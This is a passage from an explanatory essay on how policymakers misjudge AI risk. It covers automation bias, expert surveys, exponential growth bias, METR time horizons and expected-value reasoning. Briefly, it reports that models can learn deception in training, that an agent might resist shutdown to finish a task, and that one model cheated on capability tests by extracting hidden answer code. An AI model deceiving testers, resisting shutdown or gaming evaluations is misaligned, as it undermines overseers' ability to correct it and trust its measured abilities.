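A follow-up study tested a group closer to the people who make public decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets knew more about AI, although only 14% got both quiz questions right. They wrongly followed the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In the trials where the algorithm was wrong, the rates were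 about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets were more careful about the algorithm's bad advice, but both groups rejected its correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. But once they accounted for who was a cadet, a person's AI background didn't predict errors. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They all attended an American academy and took the survey in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. They were also better at recognising the aircraft during practice (77% correct against 52%), although their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

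The cadets' most useful habit was taking testing into account. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The young people from the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. A minister needs to respond to such differences when one company has tested its model thoroughly and another has barely started. However, spotting aircraft is very different from judging catastrophic risk, and nobody in either study had to decide whether an AI system was safe.

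### What experts' knowledge says about the danger

A related argument is that people dismiss catastrophic AI risk because they haven't studied it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. He asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning (the study of systems that learn from data), and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

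Many of the experts knew little about safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the concept, but according to the results, that was the share who knew it at least fairly well.

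The experts least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. For example, Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew it well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. He concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

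The correlation doesn't show who is right about the danger, because people choose what to study. People who find the idea of a dangerous AI silly won't read papers about it, while people frightened by it may read dozens. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms are probably the least likely to call astrology overrated, but that isn't evidence for astrology. A sceptic could even reverse Field's argument and say that worry comes from knowing too little about machine learning, since the most worried experts were slightly less familiar with it.

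The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A small group may have produced much of this correlation. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with the view was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If these researchers knew the concept well and most other respondents barely knew it, that alone could create a correlation of roughly this size. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

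The study also included a small experiment on whether reading changes opinions. Each expert read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts. This is at most weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of scepticism. We might expect a good introduction to reduce such scepticism at least a little, but the excerpts took only five minutes to read, and with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

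A policymaker who hears that an expert has never read any safety research should therefore give less weight to the expert's opinion of that research, but shouldn't assume that the danger is high. She could ask him to explain the argument he rejects and say which step he thinks is wrong. She should also ask a worried expert to explain the best case against worrying.

### From a wrong picture to a wrong conclusion

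Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Non-experts have cruder versions of these views and can draw bad conclusions from either.

During training, an AI model can learn to deceive without anyone programming it to. A senator may not realize this if she believes that a chatbot only follows rules its programmers wrote, and so can't surprise them. At a hearing, she might ask the head of an AI company whether anyone programmed the model to deceive users, and be satisfied when he truthfully says no. She should instead ask what the model did when testers gave it an opportunity and a reason to deceive them.

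The same belief can lead to a poor law. A bill might require companies to give their source code to inspectors, who would look for dangerous rules. The inspectors would find a program for running the model and a file of billions of numbers, and would learn little about what the model does until they tested it.

The senator's reasoning would fail even if she were right about the rules. Ordinary software often behaves in ways its makers didn't expect, because they can't foresee how its rules will work together in every situation. Patriot missile systems, for example, don't run on language models. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the systems' automated tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to three deaths. Human mistakes and a habit of relying on the automatic settings also played a part.

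A chatbot can combine information from many sources, adapt it to someone's equipment and explain why an attempt to build something went wrong. A person who thinks of it as a database might overlook these abilities and conclude that it can't help anyone build a weapon, because it only repeats what is already in a library. As the first section explained, it is uncertain how much these abilities help a real attacker. Researchers have to run experiments to find out, which would seem unnecessary to someone who thinks of the chatbot as a database.

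Survey respondents who correctly say that a language model predicts the next word might wrongly conclude from this that it can't plan a cyberattack. They would be confusing how developers train a model with what it can do afterwards. A model can reliably predict the last line of a difficult calculation only if it can work out the right result. One of Field's experts objected that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Even if that is true, an agent could cause serious damage while carrying out a user's instructions.

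Another mistake is to assume that AI has human motives. A legislator might chat with a model that says it is afraid of being switched off, and conclude that a very intelligent machine must want power because ambitious people often want power and resent being controlled. But humans got their desires through evolution, which is quite different from how a model is trained. A model that has learned from millions of novels and conversations can write a convincing plea for freedom whether or not it wants anything. The legislator could also be falsely reassured if he takes the model's politeness as proof of good intentions.

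Rejecting this picture doesn't rule out the danger, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on humanlike desires. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website online no matter what. The agent can't do this if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown would help it complete the task, even if it didn't fear death or enjoy power. Whether an actual agent would behave this way depends on its training and instructions. Developers can test for this behavior, so it is too strong to say that an agent "must" resist shutdown. Experts disagree about how likely it is. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced systems.

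People can worry about AI without thinking of it as a villain. The West Point cadets were much less likely than the public to call AI "sinister" but more likely to worry about its dangers.

### Regulating what one doesn't understand

Legislators may not need to understand AI systems in such detail to regulate them. They regulate drugs without knowing much chemistry and aircraft without being able to design a wing. For drugs, they require companies to prove in clinical trials that a drug works, and leave an agency to judge the results. They could do the same with AI. In the survey of local officials, 72% of those asked supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, although over half of the officials felt poorly informed. An official who felt poorly informed could want such rules precisely because she didn't trust herself to judge the systems.

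This is a good argument against expecting every legislator to study machine learning, but legislators still need to know enough to decide what kind of evidence to require. A legislator who knows no chemistry still knows that a drug can have unexpected side effects, so it has to be tested on people. If she thought chemists could predict a drug's effects from its formula, she might not require trials. Similarly, someone who thinks programmers write a chatbot's rules might not see why it needs testing.

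Drug and aircraft regulators also have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They employ specialists, use tests that have improved over decades, and can study many past failures. AI regulators have much less experience to draw on and have never dealt with an AI catastrophe. A company can also give a model new tools after testing, which makes the test results less informative.

Delegation works only if someone independent understands the technology. In Washington, many of the people who understand it work for AI companies, which can pay far more than Congress. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. Congressional offices that lack their own experts rely on company briefings. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of Nvidia, which employs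 many chip experts but makes its money selling chips. Its experts may be right about export rules, but legislators also need independent experts who can point out what the company left out.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. Congress abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office has taken over some of this work and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace the old office.

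The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for rebuilding it, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Another option is fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices, although some critics say these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study on generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

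It is hard to say how much such bodies improve decisions. The number of reports an office publishes doesn't show whether legislators read them or voted differently because of them. Several of the people Transformer quotes also run training programmes or have campaigned for a new office. Still, $100 million a year is a small sum for Congress, and independent staff would be useful even if catastrophic AI risk turned out to be low, since most AI bills deal with other subjects.

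Staff can't do all the thinking for a legislator, though. Hammond says congressional aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. An aide can find out how a company tested its model, but only if someone in the office knows to ask. The answer will also go out of date, because a briefing that was accurate a year ago may describe systems much weaker than the ones companies sell now.

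## Judging how fast AI is advancing

The faster AI advances, the sooner a briefing on it goes out of date. People are bad at judging the speed of anything that keeps doubling and underestimate how large it will become, which is called exponential growth bias. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* gives the example of algae that double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. The pond is still half clear on day 59. On day 50 the algae cover less than a thousandth of it, and someone walking past would probably see no problem.

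### The founding experiments

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the first known experiments on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, published in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). In one task, participants saw figures for five years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148), each about 2.7 times the one before, and estimated the figure five years later. The right answer was about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

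Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report that a simple model fits such answers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series grows as e^(bx), where x counts the years, people continue it roughly as though it grew as e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. In the example, b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply by about 1.2 each year and predict about 400. This person knows that the series grows by multiplication but uses far too small a multiplier. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that seeing more of the series didn't improve people's predictions.

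Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged exponential growth much less when it was presented as falling numbers instead of rising ones. About a quarter of participants extended the falling numerical series correctly. A minister might therefore find it easier to follow a falling figure, such as the cost of having AI do a fixed piece of work, though the experiment didn't test anything like that.

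Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value and steady doubling looks like a straight line. This should make the trend easier to extend, since the 521 people tested in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) extended linear trends accurately and with little bias. But a reader who doesn't notice the scale may see only slow, steady progress. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* confirms that either a logarithmic or a linear scale can strongly distort how people interpret a graph if it doesn't suit the context.

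### Correcting the bias during COVID-19

Researchers used the pandemic to test whether correcting the bias changes political opinions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of known US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did.

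In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than the other participants' guesses did, and they were more supportive of social distancing. If the warning had no effect on support, a difference in support at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time. But the other participants hadn't read how fast cases were doubling, so the warning may have worked by supplying that fact rather than by improving anyone's reasoning.

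The third experiment avoids this problem. All participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Fifteen days contain five doublings, so the number should grow 32-fold. Half the participants estimated the number for every third day along the way, while the others estimated only the final number. Working in steps raised the final estimates by 173% on average. It also raised support for distancing and a lockdown, and this difference was similarly unlikely to be due to chance. These probabilities are decent evidence that the effect on support exists, but they don't show how large it is.

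Research in Germany has produced similar findings. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports that 39% of the students it surveyed strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* found that short educational prompts reduced this bias and increased approval of the restrictions.

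The effect of correcting the bias on opinions about AI is less clear. Experts broadly agreed on how fast cases were doubling in March 2020, but they disagree about how fast AI is improving and how to measure it. People also had an obvious way to slow the virus, whereas a legislator who realizes that AI is advancing faster than she thought might want either stricter rules or for her country to build it before a rival does.

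None of these experiments tested officials. Lammers and colleagues cite President Trump's focus on the low number of early infections as a striking example of the bias, but he also had political reasons to sound reassuring, so his remarks are weak evidence of what he believed. Lammers and colleagues also review earlier research, which is more informative. It found the bias among people with mathematical training and people with a financial incentive to answer correctly, and the most biased people were especially confident. Legislators are probably prone to the bias too.

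### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times professionals on most of them. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

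The curve can be written as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR first measured the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two numbers imply that k is about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance on an eight-hour task. On the same curve, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

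A minister could easily misread the claim that a model has a "two-hour horizon". The two hours are how long the tasks would take a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the project could be much quicker. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would. It also can't do every two-hour office task, since METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can check the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the human testers so few and unrepresentative, that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will transform work or threaten humanity. That seems too strong, because a steep rise on a fixed set of tasks is still evidence of progress, but the criticism is a good reason not to take the hours literally.

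Whether a 50% success rate is high enough also depends on the use. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that this rate is very useful when a person checks the output, but a disaster when the output goes directly to a customer. An attacker may need to succeed only once. If ten attempts each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help mainly with that last group.

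Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on the period measured. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and added that the trend may have sped up in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days over the full period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its method a few weeks after publishing those figures. Many people now use four months as a rough figure for recent progress.

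### Why a low forecast doesn't prove the bias

Suppose the best AI model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and three advisers forecast how that horizon will grow. The first expects it to double every four months, the second every seven months, and the third expects it to gain 60 minutes every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Adding 60 minutes every 4 months |
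|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3.3 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4.9 hours | 5 hours |

At 16 months, the second and third advisers' predictions are almost the same, about a third of the first adviser's. The third may have exponential growth bias. The second doesn't, because she understands doubling and did the arithmetic correctly. She believes in a slower trend, which METR's own paper supported in 2025. An official who predicts five hours could be reasoning like either of them, or he might expect progress to slow because companies will run short of chips or money.

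To test for exponential growth bias, a researcher could tell legislators that the horizon is 60 minutes, ask them to assume that it doubles every four months, and ask what it would be in month 16. Anyone who answered five hours instead of 16 would have made a reasoning error, whatever they thought of AI. The researcher could separately ask how fast the legislators expect the horizon to double. No published study seems to have tested policymakers for this bias on AI trends.

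### How forecasters have done

Even a specialist who uses an exponential trend can make a forecast that is too low. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth she had expected for the year had already happened. She had accounted for exponential growth but had given too much weight to the older, slower trend.

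Larger groups of forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the short-range forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, who had a better general forecasting record than the specialists, gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI results that later occurred, while the specialists gave 24.6%.

Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would have been wrong on most of the AI questions at once, so these errors are not a large number of separate failures. Even well-calibrated forecasters give low probabilities to some things that happen. But the results make it hard to argue that superforecasters' caution about AI should always outweigh specialists' views. The same caution may have lowered their estimates of extinction risk, although a model can do far better on a test than they expected without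 being much more likely to kill anyone.

We can't yet use the institute's later expert panel to check whether forecasters have become better at judging the overall pace of AI progress, because its scenarios run to the end of 2030.

Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems speeding up their own development within a few years. By August 2025, progress was behind the scenario's schedule. Commenters in tdo's thread pointed out that it projected a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the end of that month, when the best model had about 75%. They also noted that its graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. One commenter couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year.

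He seems to have been right about the year, but only narrowly. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. On METR's measure, then, *AI 2027* was wrong by months, and someone who dismissed it in August 2025 would also have misjudged the next half-year.

### Following a trend past the measurements

At the end of March 2020 the US had about 200,000 known COVID-19 cases. If they had kept doubling every three days, the total would have passed the country's entire population by early May. Growth slowed, partly because people changed their behaviour. A person who has learned about exponential growth bias might make the opposite mistake and assume that anything now doubling will keep doubling.

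With AI, the latest part of the trend is also hard to measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until the autumn of 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks in that set take a person that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, METR can tell that it is very capable but not where its limit lies.

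Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean hardly any progress over the previous leader, and the high end more than three extra doublings. The result also depends on how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable methods would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

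The problem worsened in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. The Decoder reports that the results ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. A minister could hear that the model can do a day and a half of skilled work or nearly seven weeks of it, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

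An error in today's figure affects a forecast much less than a wrong doubling time, whose effect grows with every month of the forecast. If the horizon really doubles every four months, overstating today's figure by a factor of two makes the predicted date only four months too early. Even a hundredfold error is about seven doublings, which makes the date a little over two years too early.

The same doubling time may reflect different rates of improvement at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily each time the length doubled, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Lee's figures put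 GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, at 40, so most of that rise fell in the easy range and the chart may overstate progress in those years. Horizons continued to double quickly after they left the easy range, which suggests that the underlying improvement sped up.

The main dispute in late 2026 is about whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure, and the original *AI 2027* scenario gives one more than 100 times that figure. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Part of the gap comes from whose completion times METR used. An expert in a task's field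 might finish it up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

The same OpenAI research, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a more impressive picture at lower success rates. It estimates that from March to October, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%, and from 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. An adviser could describe these same agents to a minister as reliably handling a quarter of an hour of research, to reassure her, or as completing nearly half of three-hour tasks, to alarm her.

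In November, METR published more evidence, from an investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain. Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

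In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi takes the twofold acceleration to mean that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam judged the scenario far too fast that same month. They can both be reading the evidence correctly, because Zvi checks the scenario's prediction of how much AI speeds up research at one company, while Naam checks its prediction of how long a task AI can do alone. A policymaker who asks only whether *AI 2027* was "right" will get an answer that depends on which prediction the adviser has in mind.

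Officials also can't check all of this evidence. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to avoid helping competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. An official who gives a wide range for the speed of progress may be acknowledging that companies haven't shown her all the evidence.

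Later that month, METR also updated its time-horizon chart. The new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A legislator should therefore be careful about applying the doubling time for programming to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly check the answer.

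### Laws with fixed dates

The speed of AI progress matters to legislators because laws often take effect long after they are drafted. The European Union, for example, postponed its main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. This 16-month delay is as long as the period in the advisers' forecasts. If horizons double every four months, they will double four times by the end of the delay, and models will handle tasks 16 times as long. If horizons double every seven months, the tasks will be about five times as long.

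Suppose the horizon rose from 1 hour to 16 over the previous 16 months. A legislator who expects it to gain another 15 hours in the next 16 months will plan for 31 hours, but if it doubles four more times, it will reach 256 hours. She would be unwise to rely on the second figure either, since METR's tasks didn't go beyond 30 hours before its November update. But she could ask whether the law would still work in both cases.

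The delay isn't necessarily a mistake. Companies and regulators may need the time to prepare, and a rule against discrimination in hiring can make sense however capable the software becomes. These duties also mostly concern particular uses of AI rather than catastrophic risk. Fast progress is a bigger problem for rules that depend on what models can do, such as a list of dangerous abilities that companies must test for. It has also been a problem for the International AI Safety Report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that updates began to appear between editions because a yearly report to policymakers was too slow. The best models' horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year.

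A legislature can't amend a law every four months, but it can let a regulator update the list of tests, or require a review when models pass a stated level of ability instead of on a fixed date. When a committee must choose a date, it could copy the third COVID-19 experiment and ask its advisers to forecast AI's abilities at four-month intervals until then. The advisers should state the doubling time they assume, so that members can see whether a low forecast comes from a belief about AI or an arithmetic mistake.

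## Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

A committee that agrees on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and how soon it could happen, still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. The standard approach is to compare expected losses. A danger's expected loss is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, and a safety measure is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected loss.

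Suppose two programmes cost the same. One is certain to save 1,000 lives. The other reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.99%. That one-in-10,000 reduction saves 10,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the first programme.

Many people would still choose the first programme. The second has a 99.99% chance of making no difference, nobody would ever know whether it had made one, and voters rarely reward a government for a disaster that didn't happen.

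### Objections to the arithmetic

The best-known early objection comes from the St Petersburg paradox, a gambling puzzle that Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) recount in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In the usual version, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and the number of possible results is unlimited, so the average payout is infinite. Yet people will pay only a small sum to play.

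The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot of money. This reasoning is sensible for dollars but hard to apply to deaths, because the ten-thousandth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first.

Philosophers have a modern version, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger says he will use magic to kill a vast number of people unless you give him five dollars. Even if you think he is lying, he can name enough victims to make the expected loss worth more than five dollars, unless the probability you assign to his claims falls as fast as they grow. Most people think it would be absurd to pay, and some philosophers conclude that we should ignore very small probabilities. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, which would put the second programme right at the limit.

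It isn't obvious, though, whether a government should compare such a limit with the chance of the disaster or with the programme's effect on that chance. In the example, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and only the programme's effect is tiny. Fifty such programmes could together halve the chance of disaster, but a government that dismissed each one as too small to matter would adopt none of them.

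Risk aversion can favour either programme. It favours the first if a minister sees the second as a long shot at doing some good, and the second if she sees it as insurance against the worst outcome. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also mention a lexical precautionary principle, which puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of any ordinary benefit. This rule would favour the second programme even if the reduction in risk were one in a trillion.

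A minister can also accept the method but distrust the inputs. The second programme is the better choice only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.001 percentage points. If the analysts overstated its effect more than tenfold, the first programme is better. Errors of that size are easy to make about AI.

So someone who chooses the first programme hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. It would be more worrying if her choice stayed the same no matter how many lives the second programme could save or how likely the disaster was, and she couldn't explain why.

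### Why people may care too little

In an experiment on scope insensitivity from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average offer was $80 among people told that 2,000 birds died each year, $78 among those told 20,000, and $88 among those told 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the average offer by 10%.

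Each person saw only one number and had no easy way to tell whether it was large. They may have pictured a single bird covered in oil and decided what that picture was worth. The Dutch local politicians who budgeted similar amounts for dealing with nuisances caused by 23 and 53 people may have done something like this too. An official who reads about one AI disaster at a time could easily give an attack that kills 10,000 people the same priority as one that kills 10 million.

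In a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such biases lead people to neglect the largest dangers. He thought that human extinction puts people into a different frame of mind, in which someone who would never hurt a child can calmly wonder whether the species deserves to survive. He also pointed to research finding that people on flood plains prepare for floods like the ones they remember but not for larger ones.

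The law professor Jonathan Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that voters don't demand protection from catastrophes that have never happened. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, and these catastrophes have no examples. Wiener added that large numbers of deaths numb people, and that courts can't deter a company by threatening to punish it after a disaster that would destroy the courts too.

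Yudkowsky and Wiener predict that the public will treat extinction as remote or unimportant. Coleman and colleagues got a more complicated result when they surveyed 185 Americans in 2022. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become the very highest priority of governments and society, and the median answer was 30%. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40%.

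Some of these people contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked the Americans directly, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies it shouldn't be. These shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the sample must have said both. They may have heard "very highest priority" as just a strong way of saying "important".

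Another 251 Americans were asked to rank eight problems. They put extinction behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. This ranking isn't clearly a mistake. A 5% chance that eight billion people die this century is an expected loss of about four million lives a year, more than three times the number who die on the world's roads, so extinction belongs above car crashes. Whether it belongs above healthcare depends on how much good additional money would do in each field. A person might also think that helping people who are suffering now is more urgent.

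### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tried to correct scope insensitivity in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth. Thinking about the city first lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it hardly changed how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and five other problems.

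The researchers also gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the arithmetic used in the example of the two programmes. About 85% of the trainees got at least two of three practice problems right. When they applied the method to extinction, their thresholds and priorities were almost the same as those of people without the training. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among the untrained. They may have felt freer to give a low estimate after learning that a small probability can matter.

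Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. But the untrained groups in the two experiments answered very similar questions two months apart and averaged +0.54 and −0.68, on a scale from −3 (favour the other problem) to +3 (favour preventing extinction). The groups were different people and answered the questions in a different order, but a gap that large still suggests that the priorities people state in surveys can change quite a lot, even if a lesson in arithmetic doesn't change them. These results give a minister no reason to expect that a short training session will make her colleagues weigh rare disasters better.

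### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Most AI catastrophes that people describe would leave survivors. To study how much worse people consider extinction, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order from best to worst, including 83% of Britons and 88% of Americans who read the plain version. The researchers then asked only these people whether the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than that between the last two.

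Going from no deaths to 80% of humanity dead means four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%. But only the second step removes any possibility of recovery and prevents all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who came up with the comparison, thought the second step was worse and predicted that most people would disagree.

He was right about most people, since only 23% of Britons and 19% of Americans given the plain version judged the second difference to be greater. The researchers gave other participants modified versions.

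| Version of the question | Britons who judged the second difference greater | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
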